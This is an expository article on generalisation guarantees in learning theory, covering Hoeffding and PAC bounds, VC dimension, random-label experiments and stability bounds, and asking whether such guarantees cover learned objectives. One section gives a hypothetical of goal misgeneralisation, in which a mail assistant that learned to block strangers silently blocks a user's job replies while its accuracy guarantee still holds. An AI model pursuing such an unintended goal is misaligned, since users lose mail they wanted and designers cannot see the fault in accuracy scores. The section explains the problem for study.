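# Generalisation Guarantees in Statistical Learning Theory and Whether They Extend to Learned Objectives

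## What a generalisation guarantee says

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of rules fitted to data. Its basic question is how well a rule that did well on the examples it was fitted to will do on new ones. A generalisation guarantee is a theorem that limits how much the rule's scores on the fitted and new examples can differ, under stated assumptions about where the examples come from. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid much of the groundwork by 1971, and computer scientists took up the subject in the 1980s.

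Most generalisation guarantees concern error rates and similar scores. But an AI system can score well and still pursue a goal other than the one its designers intended. Whether a guarantee can rule this out depends on exactly what it covers.

### The terms, with a spam filter

For a spam filter, an *example* is one email together with its correct label. The *distribution*, D, assigns a probability to every labelled email that might arrive. In practice nobody knows D, and nobody needs to. The *loss* is a number that scores the filter's output on one example, and lower is better. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

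The *population risk* of a filter is its expected loss on a fresh example from D. With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the probability that the filter gets the next email wrong, and accuracy is one minus the average loss. The *empirical risk* is the filter's average loss on a particular sample of n emails. People want to know the population risk, but the sample only lets them compute the empirical risk. When the filter was trained on that sample, the population risk minus the empirical risk is called the *generalisation gap*. The population risk therefore equals the empirical risk plus the gap, an identity that Hardt and Recht (2021) call tautological but important in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. Training reduces the empirical risk, and the theorems concern the gap.

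The guarantee assumes that the examples are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same distribution D. Real email can easily violate this assumption. If a sample of 10,000 emails is 100 messages with 100 copies of each, it holds about as much information as 100 emails.

### A filter fixed in advance

Suppose someone hands over a finished filter, and only afterwards do we collect n i.i.d. emails and count its errors. The count is then an average of n independent numbers, each between 0 and 1, and each with the population risk as its expected value. Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, bounded how far such averages stray. For any margin t,

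P(|empirical risk − population risk| > t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

Set the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two risks differ by at most

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. So if the filter errs on 3% of the sample, its population risk is at most about 4.4%, unless the sample is among the at most 5% for which the bound fails.

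The margin depends on the number of emails in the sample, but not on the number in the world. Going from δ = 0.05 to one in a million only widens it from 1.4 to 2.7 points. Halving the margin takes four times the data, and a margin of a tenth of a point at δ = 0.05 takes about 1.8 million emails. The formula doesn't depend on how the filter works, so it applies equally to a neural network and a list of forbidden words.

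### A filter chosen by looking at the data

All of this fails if the same emails were also used to choose the filter. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes a filter that stores every email its user has marked as spam, discards exact matches and lets everything else through. Its empirical risk on the stored emails is zero, but its risk on new mail is 50% if half of that mail is spam and none of it repeats a stored email.

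The argument fails at the claim about expected values. For a fixed filter, the loss on each sampled email has the population risk as its mean. If the filter was built from those emails, its losses on them are neither independent nor centred on the population risk. The same problem arises when a filter is chosen for its performance on the sample, even if every candidate existed beforehand. Suppose there are ten distinct emails and 1,024 filters, one for each possible way of labelling the ten. Exactly one filter labels all ten correctly. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each filter individually, but choosing the one with a perfect score gives no information about how it will label an eleventh email.

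Neural networks can do this on a large scale. Hardt and Recht describe an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset with ten classes and 50,000 training examples. When the true labels were replaced with random ones, the usual training procedure still drove the training loss to zero, but the test error rose to 90%, the same as random guessing. The generalisation gap was therefore about 90 points, whereas Hoeffding's margin for one fixed model and 50,000 examples is 0.6 points.

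There are two ways to avoid the problem. One is to test the chosen filter on emails that were not used to choose it, so that the filter counts as fixed with respect to the new sample. The other is to prove a bound that holds simultaneously for every filter the procedure could have chosen.

### Probably approximately correct

A guarantee for a learning procedure, rather than for a single model, needs a definition of success. The standard one descends from *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which deals with yes-or-no concepts defined on lists of true-or-false properties. The learner receives positive examples of the concept, drawn from an arbitrary distribution, and may also have access to an oracle that classifies cases on request. Valiant calls a class of rules learnable if a single algorithm works for every rule in the class and every such distribution. With probability at least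 1 − 1/h, the algorithm must output a rule that accepts no negative cases and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the positive ones. Its running time must be polynomial in the number of properties, the size of the rule being learned and h.

Valiant uses one parameter, h, for both error and confidence to keep the statements short. Textbooks now use separate parameters and often leave out running time. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version, a *hypothesis class* is the set of models the algorithm could output, fixed before the data is seen. The class is *PAC learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") if there is an algorithm and a sample size m(ε, δ) that meet the following condition. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and every distribution D on which some model in the class makes no errors, the algorithm, given m(ε, δ) i.i.d. examples from D, outputs a model with population risk at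 most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size can depend on ε, δ and the class, but not on D. For yes-or-no rules, whether such a sample size exists depends on the class's VC dimension, a measure of its richness.

Valiant illustrates the two parameters with an urn containing marbles of S types in unknown proportions. The aim is to draw enough marbles that the types not yet drawn make up less than 1% of the urn. By his bound, 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, with h = 100 for 1% error and 99% confidence. For ten types, that is about 2,900 draws, whatever the proportions. The bound allows for 1% error because very rare types may never be drawn, and for a 1% chance of failure because the draws may be unrepresentative by chance. If every marble is a different type, however, a small sample reveals almost nothing about the rest.

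ε is the tolerated error and δ is the tolerated chance of a misleading sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine a visitor to an island where 70% of the papayas are tasty, who happens to taste only bad ones, concludes that all papayas are bad and is wrong 70% of the time. δ bounds the probability, over samples, of that kind of accident. Once the filter is trained, its population risk is fixed and either exceeds ε or does not. δ describes how often the procedure would go wrong if someone repeated it with fresh samples from D. A δ of 0.05 does not mean a 95% chance that the filter will still work next year, because the theorem assigns no probability to D changing.

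The definition above covers the *realisable* case, in which some model in the class is perfect. This is a strong assumption for spam, because two people can receive the same newsletter and label it differently, and no rule that looks only at the text can be right for both. The *agnostic* definition drops the assumption and requires only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the population risk of the output is at most ε above that of the best model in the class. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, notes that an algorithm that meets the agnostic definition also meets the realisable one, since the best risk in the realisable case is zero.

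The two guarantees differ greatly in practice. An agnostic guarantee with ε = 1% allows a filter to err on 31% of emails if the best filter in the class errs on 30%. The realisable case also tends to need less data, because the algorithm can discard any candidate after a single mistake when a perfect filter exists. A candidate with a true error rate of 1% has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of classifying 1,000 emails without a mistake. In the agnostic case every candidate makes mistakes, so the algorithm has to estimate error rates and compare them.

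### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The *no-free-lunch theorem* rules out an algorithm that needs no hypothesis class and learns whatever there is to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state it for yes-or-no classification. For any learning algorithm and any sample size smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some rule has zero error, but on which the algorithm, with probability at least 1/7, outputs a rule with an error of at least 1/8. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a formal proof of this version that a computer can check.

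To see why, suppose there are 20,000 possible emails, all equally likely, and a coin toss decides whether each one is spam. The algorithm gets 10,000 labelled draws, so at least half of the emails remain unseen. On an unseen email, any algorithm's answer matches the coin half the time on average. Its expected error, averaged over all possible labellings, is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼. At least one labelling must then give an expected error of ¼ or more, and that labelling is the hard case in the theorem. The 1/7 and 1/8 follow because an error rate that averages at least ¼ and cannot exceed 1 must be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. An algorithm that started with a short list of candidate labellings, including the right one, would have found it quickly.

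The theorem implies that a sample alone cannot determine how to treat unseen inputs, so learning theory also relies on the choice of hypothesis class. Sutherland connects this to David Hume's problem of induction, the point that past sunrises do not by themselves imply another one. The theorem does not give a single problem on which an algorithm fails at every sample size, because the hard distribution depends on both the algorithm and the sample size. Nor does it imply that all algorithms are equally good in practice. As Sutherland remarks, the world is not uniformly random, and experience shows that some hypothesis classes work better than others.

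The theory also gives little help in choosing a sensible class. Sutherland observes that the usual measures of complexity apply to sets of rules and don't define what makes a single rule simple. If every filter in a reasonable class has its answers reversed on the same arbitrary collection of emails, the new filters are absurd, but their class has the same VC dimension as the original. Bounds based on that dimension are therefore exactly as tight for the new class. A guarantee limits how misleading the sample can be about the models in a class, but it doesn't show that the class contains a rule anyone would want.

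### Four claims that are easy to run together

Suppose a filter errs on 1% of 10,000 fresh emails. Someone who hears that it "generalises" might take that to mean any of these:

- its accuracy carries over to new data from the same source;
- some other score carries over too;
- its performance survives a change of source;
- it pursues the objective that its designers intended.

Hoeffding's inequality supports the claim about accuracy directly: with 95% confidence the population risk is below 2.4%.

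The inequality also works for other bounded losses, but the margin grows in proportion to the range of the loss. Suppose letting a spam message through has a loss of 1 and losing a wanted email has a loss of 100. With 10,000 emails, the margin on the average loss per email is now about 1.4, while a filter that does nothing has an average loss of at most 1. The bound is still true, but it is too loose to be useful at this sample size. The low error rate doesn't guarantee a low average loss either, because all of the 1% of errors could be lost job offers.

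The theorem no longer applies if the source of the data changes, because every quantity in it refers to the same distribution D. Spammers cause such a change when they rewrite their messages to get past filters. A bound on the risk under D implies nothing about the risk under a different distribution without an assumption that links the two.

The *intended objective* is what the designers want the system to pursue in every situation it may meet. The *learned objective* is the goal that best describes what the trained system pursues, judged by either its behaviour or its internal workings. These terms fit a plain spam filter poorly, so consider an assistant that can also block senders and cancel subscriptions. Its designers want it to keep out unwanted mail. In all of its training data, the unwanted mail came from strangers and the wanted mail from known contacts. "Keep out unwanted mail"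 and "keep out strangers" therefore call for the same action on every example, and an assistant with either goal has the same loss. Later the user applies for jobs, the replies come from strangers, and an assistant with the second goal blocks them all. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

Having the wrong goal and facing a change of source are different problems, though they overlap. An assistant with the right goal may do badly on mail in a language it has never processed, which is a failure of competence. One with the wrong goal may go through many changes of source without causing harm, as long as no stranger writes with something the user wants to read. The wrong goal can also cause harm without any change of source. If wanted emails from strangers make up one email in 100,000 under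 D itself, a sample of 10,000 contains none of them about 90% of the time, and the assistant that blocks strangers can have a population risk of 0.001%. The guarantee on its accuracy would be correct, but the user would still never hear about the job.

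## Theorems that cover every hypothesis in a class

If a bound holds simultaneously for every model an algorithm could pick, it also covers the model the algorithm picks after looking at the sample. Statisticians call this *uniform convergence*. With probability at least 1 − δ over samples, every model in the class has an empirical risk within some margin of its population risk.

### Finite classes

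Suppose the class contains N filters. For each one, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that its two risks differ by more than t at no more than 2·exp(−2nt²). The *union bound* is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. So the probability that any of the N filters is off by more than t is at most

2N·exp(−2nt²).

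Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin

√( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

This formula differs from the single-filter formula only in the added term ln N, so the margin grows slowly with the number of filters, N. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 points for one filter and 2.3 points for 1,024 filters.

The bound also justifies *empirical risk minimisation*, the rule of picking the model with the fewest errors on the sample. The chosen filter's population risk is at most t above its empirical risk. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of the best filter in the class, which is at most t above the best filter's population risk. The chosen filter's population risk is therefore at most 2t above the best filter's.

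At most 2^1000 filters can be written down in 1,000 bits, so ln N is about 693 and the margin is √(696.8/20,000) ≈ 0.187, or about 19 percentage points. That is wide, but the bound is still informative for a filter with 3% errors on the sample. A neural network with a million 32-bit parameters takes 32 million bits to describe, so for the class of such networks ln N is about 22 million and the margin is about 33, or 3,300 percentage points. No error rate exceeds 100%, so the bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but adds nothing to what we knew without data. It would take about 1.1 billion emails to bring the margin down to 10 points.

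The bound is tighter in the realisable case, where some filter in the class is perfect. A filter with a population risk above ε classifies n emails without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that at least one such filter makes no mistakes is at most N·exp(−εn). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every filter that makes no mistakes on the n emails has a population risk of at most (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n. For the 1,000-bit filters, this is 7 points instead of 19, because the bound no longer has a square root.

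### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Many useful classes are infinite. Suppose a program gives every email a score, and a *threshold* filter marks an email as spam if its score is above a cutoff. There is one filter for every real number, so ln N is infinite. But on n emails with different scores, the filters produce only n + 1 different labellings, because moving the cutoff within the gap between two neighbouring scores changes no labels. The *growth function* G(n) of a class is the largest number of labellings that its members can produce on n examples. For thresholds it is n + 1, and for any class it is at most 2ⁿ.

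Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that the growth function can take the place of N. The difficulty is that two filters can agree on the whole sample and differ elsewhere, so their population risks can differ. The proof gets round this with an imaginary second sample of n emails. If a filter's empirical risk is far from its population risk, it is probably also far from its average loss on the second sample. It is then enough to compare the two samples, which together contain only 2n emails and allow at most G(2n) labellings. The union bound over those labellings puts the probability that any member of the class is off by more than t at no more than

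4·G(2n)·exp(−nt²/8),

once n is at least 2/t².

This is useful only if G grows more slowly than the exponential factor shrinks. A class *shatters* a set of examples if it produces every possible labelling of them, and its *VC dimension*, d, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have d = 1. They shatter any single email but no pair, because no cutoff marks the lower-scoring email as spam and lets the higher-scoring one through.

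The class of *half-planes* has d = 3. Each email is a point plotted by two features, and each hypothesis labels everything on one side of a straight line as spam. A line can split three points in all eight ways if they don't lie on a common line, but no set of four points can be split in all sixteen ways. If one point lies inside or on the edge of the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

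The growth function can equal 2ⁿ only up to n = d. Beyond that it is at most (en/d)^d, a polynomial in n, so the exponential factor in the bound eventually shrinks faster than the growth function rises. Half-planes produce at most about 400 million labellings of 20,000 points. For n = 10,000, the formula above gives a margin of about 14 percentage points, which is ten times the margin for a single filter but is finite even though the class is infinite.

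The number of parameters is not a reliable substitute for d. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, gives the standard counterexample, the class of sine curves sin(αx), which has one adjustable parameter but infinite VC dimension, because a suitable α can fit any labelling of arbitrarily many well-placed points. In neural networks, however, the VC dimension grows with the number of weights.

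### How many examples it takes

Up to constant factors, the number of examples that a class of VC dimension d requires is

- (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realisable case;
- (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case.

The realisable figure is for the best algorithms. An algorithm that picks an arbitrary model with no errors on the sample can need an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the d term. Cutting ε from 10% to 1% takes ten times the data in the realisable case and a hundred times in the agnostic one. The realisable and agnostic figures both assume the worst distribution, so learning from an easier one may take much less data.

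The *fundamental theorem of statistical learning* is that, for yes-or-no classification, four properties of a class are equivalent: it has uniform convergence, it is PAC learnable, empirical risk minimisation learns it, and its VC dimension d is finite. If d is infinite, then for any n the class shatters some set of 2n emails, meaning that it contains every labelling of them. The coin-toss argument behind the no-free-lunch theorem then applies, so no sample size is enough for every distribution, though the same class may be easy to learn on a particular one.

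*Rademacher complexity* is a measure of richness that depends on the inputs at hand and not on the worst possible set. Let each model output +1 or −1, toss a fair coin σᵢ = ±1 for every input xᵢ, and find the model that best matches the tosses. The average over all tosses is

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

A single fixed rule has R = 0, and a class that shatters the sample has R = 1. A value of 0.2 means that the best-matching rule agrees with about 60% of the tosses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

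population risk ≤ empirical risk + R + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The last term is about 4 percentage points for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. R doesn't depend on the true labels, and it can be far smaller than the VC dimension suggests if the hypotheses in the class vary little on the given inputs.

### In what sense the theory favours simplicity

All of these bounds are tighter for a less expressive class, and textbooks often present this as support for Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable. Sterkenburg defends a qualified version of this argument. A guarantee that holds for all distributions requires a class of finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. So it makes sense to express what one knows about the problem in as small a class as that knowledge allows.

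As with the class of reversed filters, the margin doesn't depend on how simple the individual rules are. Sterkenburg cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who pointed out in 1978 that the number of hypotheses is what matters. The margin would still be 19 points if the 1,000-bit filters were replaced with any other 2^1000 filters, each a billion bits long. Whether a filter counts as short also depends on the language it is written in.

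The class must be chosen before anyone sees the data. Someone who has seen the emails could define a class containing only a filter that fits them perfectly, which would make ln N zero and the margin tiny. Hoeffding's inequality would not justify that margin, because it does not cover a class that depends on the sample.

A small class may not contain a model with low population risk. The chosen model's population risk is the lowest risk in the class (the *approximation error*) plus the amount by which the chosen model's risk exceeds it (the *estimation error*). The theorems limit only the estimation error. Vapnik's *structural risk minimisation* is meant to balance the two errors. It takes a sequence of classes of growing VC dimension, divides δ among them, and picks the model with the lowest sum of empirical risk and the margin for its class.

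Sterkenburg, in a 2025 sequel to *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, argues that this penalty on richer classes does not assume that the truth is simple. He compares it to a bet with little to lose. With 100 nested classes of VC dimension 1 to 100, the penalty roughly halves the error term in the guarantee if the best model is already in the 25th class, compared with treating all 100 as one big class. If the best model is only in the last class, the error term grows by about 2% on his formula. If the bet fails, a high training error or the selection of a model from late in the sequence will probably reveal it. I think the argument is weakest on the ordering of the classes, which the theory leaves entirely to the user.

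### Networks that fit random labels

Modern image classifiers often have far more weights than training examples, which makes all of these bounds vacuous, yet they do well on new images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used the random-label experiment that Hardt and Recht describe to test whether the class such a network effectively uses is much smaller than its weight count suggests.

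They used the same settings for the true CIFAR-10 labels and the random ones. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.65 million weights, fitted both perfectly, but its test accuracy fell from 86% with the true labels to chance with the random ones. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. When they randomised only some of the labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network matched 95.2% of the random labels.

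A class that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to 1, so the Rademacher bound is vacuous. The same problem affects any distribution-free bound that depends only on the class, the images and the training error, because all three are the same in the runs with true and random labels. A valid bound must be at least 90 points, the true gap with random labels, so it is also at least 90 points with the true labels, where the gap was 14 points. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to uniform stability, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the loss.

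*Regularisation*, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, doesn't explain most of Inception's test accuracy. Two common techniques together raised it from 86% to 89%. With one of them, weight decay, Inception could still fit the random labels, though another network, AlexNet, could not. The number of weights also explains little. A plainer network with 1.74 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels too, but only 52% on the test images.

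A vacuous bound is still true, so these results do not refute the theorems. Bounds that take account of the labels or the training procedure could still be informative, because training on real labels may reach only a small, well-behaved part of the class. Networks also do more than memorise random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels aligns the main directions of variation in a network's weights with those in the images, which can make later training on new images easier.

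### When even the smallest class is too large

Many researchers took up the idea of a smaller effective class and replaced the weight count in the bounds with measures of the trained weights, such as their distance from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that these measures grow with the amount of data. In their experiments on handwritten digits, test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43) as the training set size n grew, while two prominent bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. The bounds behaved better when each training step used more examples.

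They then asked what would happen with the smallest usable class, which contains only the models that the algorithm outputs on all but a fraction δ of samples. Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label, and very many coordinates of random noise. One pass of gradient descent gives the classifier a correct weight on the signal, but it also adds each training example's noise, multiplied by its label, to the weights on the noise coordinates.

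The classifier is correct when an input's total score is positive. With the chosen constants, the signal adds 4 to every input's score. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the stored noise adds almost nothing to the score of a fresh input, and the classifier gets almost all fresh inputs right. On a training example, the stored noise includes that example's own noise and adds about 32.

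If we flip the sign of the noise in every training example and leave the signal and label unchanged, the stored noise contributes about −32 and the total is about −28, so the classifier gets all of these mirrored examples wrong. But the mirrored sample is exactly as likely under D as the original, because the noise is symmetric.

A uniform bound must hold for every remaining model on every remaining sample. It may exclude a fraction δ of samples, but it must exclude the same ones for all models. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that these exclusions never remove every pair in which a model with a test error below ε has an empirical risk of 1 on the sample. The bound's margin must therefore be at least 1 − ε. They found the same pattern in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two nested spheres. The network did well on new points, but when they moved each training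 point to the other sphere and switched its label, it misclassified the entire resulting set.

The proof concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far a model's error on a sample can rise above its true error as well as how far it can fall below it. The mirrored sample breaks only the first limit, which is harmless because the model's true error is lower than the sample suggests. The theorem would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, though Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to get one from existing tools. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation. They conjecture, but have not proved, that their result extends from these constructed tasks to ordinary image networks.

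Deleting the stored noise also gets round the example, because it leaves a classifier with few parameters and a good uniform bound. Nagarajan and Kolter object that this doesn't fully explain why the original classifier does well. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) replies that one can bound the risk of a simpler stand-in and separately bound how much the original differs from it.

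### Bounds that would be tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) go beyond uniform convergence in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. They call a bound *uniformly tight* if it is close to the population risk for every algorithm and every distribution. An earlier empirical study examined more than a dozen published bounds and found none that were uniformly tight. Gastpar and colleagues prove that no bound can be if it depends only on the class, the training sample and the chosen model, and the sample size is at most half the VC dimension. Any such estimate of the risk must be off by about 1/8 or more in a large share of cases.

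The argument resembles the coin-toss one. Suppose the class shatters d inputs, the inputs are labelled at random, and at most half of the labels are revealed. Now consider a model that fits the revealed labels, which could have been produced in two ways. In the first case, the algorithm always outputs this model, and the model happens to match every true label, so its risk is 0. In the second, the algorithm picked the model at random from all those that fit, so it is wrong on about half of the hidden inputs and its risk is at least about ¼. The sample and the model are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the risk based only on them is also the same, and it is off by at least about 1/8 in one of the cases.

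Knowing the algorithm helps only up to a point. Gastpar and colleagues also prove a trade-off for bounds that depend on the algorithm: if it does well on certain problems within a rich enough class, no estimate of its risk can be accurate across all distributions. One of their examples has 11 possible labels and rules that disagree on 10/11 of all inputs. An algorithm biased towards some of these rules has a risk of either 0 or about 0.91. Any estimate is off by at least 0.45 in more than 40% of cases, and choosing between the two values by coin toss would do almost as well.

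The theorems don't show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network and dataset. They also don't apply to estimates from held-out data, because the bounds they cover by definition don't use any. A bound can still be tight if it comes with an explicit assumption about the distribution or about what the algorithm cannot learn. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may dispute which published bounds their results cover, or deny that uniform tightness matters when one can check a bound on the case at hand.

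### Simple models instead of simple classes

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation for the results of Zhang and colleagues. A popular proposal is that, among the many models that fit the training data perfectly, training tends to find a simple one, such as one with small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that this changes the meaning of simplicity. The classical theorems link a low-capacity class to a small generalisation gap, but no comparable theorem does so for the simplicity of a single model. They argue that using the same word in both cases obscures the lack of such a theorem.

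If two models fit the training data perfectly, then for every distribution on which the simpler one does better on new data, there is another on which it does worse. The proposal may still be right about images, but an explanation of this kind needs an assumption about the data as well as a fact about training.

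## Theorems about stable learning algorithms

The bounds in the previous section depend on which models an algorithm could output, while those in this section depend on how much the output changes when the training data change a little. If no single training email has much influence on a spam filter, the filter cannot do much better on its training emails than on new ones. In the 1970s statisticians used this idea to analyse nearest-neighbour rules, which label a new email by a vote among the most similar stored ones. These rules have infinite VC dimension, so the theorems about hypothesis classes don't give useful bounds for them.

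Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, turned the idea into a general theory. Under the now usual definition, an algorithm has *uniform stability* γ if replacing any one example in any training sample changes the trained model's loss by at most γ on every possible example. If the algorithm makes random choices, the definition compares expected losses over those choices.

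### The swapping argument

Let S be a sample z₁, …, zₙ, let z′ be one extra draw from the same distribution, and let Sⁱ be the sample with zᵢ replaced by z′. Let A(S) be the model trained on S. The expected population risk is the expected loss of A(S) on z′, which was not used in training. The expected empirical risk is the average over i of the expected loss of A(S) on zᵢ.

Since zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from the same distribution, we can exchange their names without changing any expectation. The expected loss of A(S) on zᵢ therefore equals the expected loss of A(Sⁱ) on z′, which gives

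expected gap = average over i of E[ loss of A(S) on z′ − loss of A(Sⁱ) on z′ ].

Each term compares two models on the same email. The models' training samples differ in one example, so by the definition of γ, no term can exceed γ in size, and neither can the expected generalisation gap. The proof doesn't involve a hypothesis class.

The filter that stores spam and discards exact matches has the worst possible stability, γ = 1, because replacing one stored email changes the classification of that email from right to wrong. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that, for an algorithm without random choices, uniform stability in the 0-or-1 loss can only be 0 or 1. It is 0 only if the algorithm returns the same classifier whatever the data. Useful stability results therefore need either a graded loss, which changes gradually with a model's score, or a randomised algorithm.

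### Why a penalty on the weights gives stability

Suppose a filter is a list of weights w, and training minimises

average loss on the sample + λ‖w‖².

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The loss must be convex in w, meaning that the loss at the midpoint between any two weight vectors is at most the average of the losses at those two vectors. L is the most that the loss on any example can change per unit of distance in w.

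Let w minimise this objective for one sample and w′ for a sample with one email replaced. Because of the penalty, moving from the minimiser to the other weights raises each objective by at least λ‖w − w′‖². The two rises therefore add up to at least 2λ‖w − w′‖². But the objectives differ only in one email's share of the average, so the rises can add up to at most 2L‖w − w′‖/n. Hence ‖w − w′‖ ≤ L/(λn). The loss on any email changes by at most L times that distance, so

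γ ≤ L²/(λn).

This agrees with Bousquet and Elisseeff, who prove a bound half as large for removing an example and note that replacing one at most doubles it.

Suppose n = 10,000, λ = 0.01 and the loss is the *hinge loss*, which is zero for a confidently correct score and rises steadily as the score moves the wrong way. If every email's feature vector has length at most 1, then L = 1 and γ ≤ 0.01. If we cap the loss at 1, every wrong verdict still has a loss of 1, and the capped loss is on average at most 0.01 higher on fresh mail than on the training mail, regardless of the number of features.

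With λ = 1 the bound falls to 0.0001, but the penalty then limits the weights to a length of at most 1, and the filter may be unable to give a confident score even to obvious spam. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, observe that the best balance between fit and stability typically occurs at γ of order 1/√n. In the example, λ = 0.01 gives exactly γ = 1/√n, and the rest of the theory largely concerns that case.

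### Stochastic gradient descent

Most models today are trained with *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly picks a random training example and moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss on it. Training often stops before reaching a minimum, so the argument about minimisers doesn't apply. In *Train faster, generalize better* (2015), Hardt, Recht and Singer analysed the steps instead.

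They imagine two runs with the same random choices, on samples that differ in one email. At each step there is a probability of 1 − 1/n that both runs use the same email. If the loss is convex and *smooth*, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most β, and the step size is at most 2/β, such a step never moves the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n the runs use different emails. Each then moves by at most L times the step size αₜ, so the distance grows by at most 2Lαₜ. Adding up the steps and multiplying by L to turn distance into loss gives

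γ ≤ (2L²/n) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T).

Ten passes over 10,000 emails with L = 1 and a step size of 0.001 give γ ≤ 0.02. Training twice as long doubles the bound, which explains the paper's title. Adding a penalty on the weights removes the dependence on training time. The bound again has the form L²/(λn), but L must then include the slope of the penalty.

Uniform convergence can give much weaker bounds on such problems, because its bounds must cover every algorithm that minimises empirical risk, including the worst. Feldman and Vondrak cite a result that some of these algorithms have a gap √d times that of stochastic gradient descent, where d is the number of weights. For a million weights, that is a factor of 1,000.

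Neural networks do not have convex losses, and here the theorem becomes much weaker. A step on a shared example can now multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + αₜβ, so small differences compound. Hardt and colleagues use the fact that the runs are identical until the differing example first turns up, which is usually late. They also require step sizes of at most c/t at step t, so the steps are already small by then. For losses between 0 and 1, the resulting bound grows roughly as

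T^(βc/(βc+1)) / n.

With n = 10,000, T = 100,000 and L = c = 1, the full formula gives a bound of about 0.09 if β = 1, but a vacuous bound of about 4 if β = 10. Step sizes that shrink like 1/t are also much smaller than those in ordinary network training.

### From an average to a high probability

A small expected gap does not rule out large gaps on individual samples. A gap of +0.5 on half of all samples and −0.5 on the other half averages zero. To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, Bousquet and Elisseeff note that replacing one email changes the population risk by at most γ and the empirical risk by at most γ + 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's to any quantity on which each independent draw has limited influence. For losses between 0 and 1, it gives

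gap ≤ γ + (2γ + 1/n) · √( n ln(1/δ) / 2 ).

For the filter with γ = 0.01, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2.5, although the loss never exceeds 1. If γ = 1/√n, the bound stays above 2.4 for every n, because the √n in the formula cancels the decrease in γ.

Feldman and Vondrak made the first large improvement, with a method from research on privacy. They imagine running the algorithm on many independent samples and then picking out a run with nearly the largest gap, using a selection rule that is itself stable. Stability keeps the expected gap of the selected run small, so large gaps must be rare. Their bound is

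gap ≤ 8 · √( (2γ + 1/n) · ln(8/δ) ).

At γ = 1/√n, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), but its constants are so large that at δ = 0.05 it only falls below 1 at around 420,000 examples. The same paper bounds the expected square of the gap by 16γ² + 2/n, which is more useful for the spam filter. Chebyshev's inequality turns a bound on the expected square into one on the probability of a large value, and it gives a gap below 0.19 with 95% confidence for the filter.

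That approach fails when δ has to be small. Suppose someone trains 1,000 versions of the filter and picks the best. The union bound then requires δ = 0.00005 for each, and Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of 6. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, cite this kind of tuning as a reason to seek bounds that grow only with log(1/δ). One of their ideas is to bound the gap on n examples using the gap on a smaller number m. Minimising γ√m + 1/√m over m recovers a bound of order √γ. Repeating the reduction about log n times, while trimming the range of the losses, improves the dependence from √γ to γ, up to logarithmic factors. They used this to prove nearly optimal high-probability guarantees for penalised convex learning and for gradient descent with several passes over the data, both previously open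 problems.

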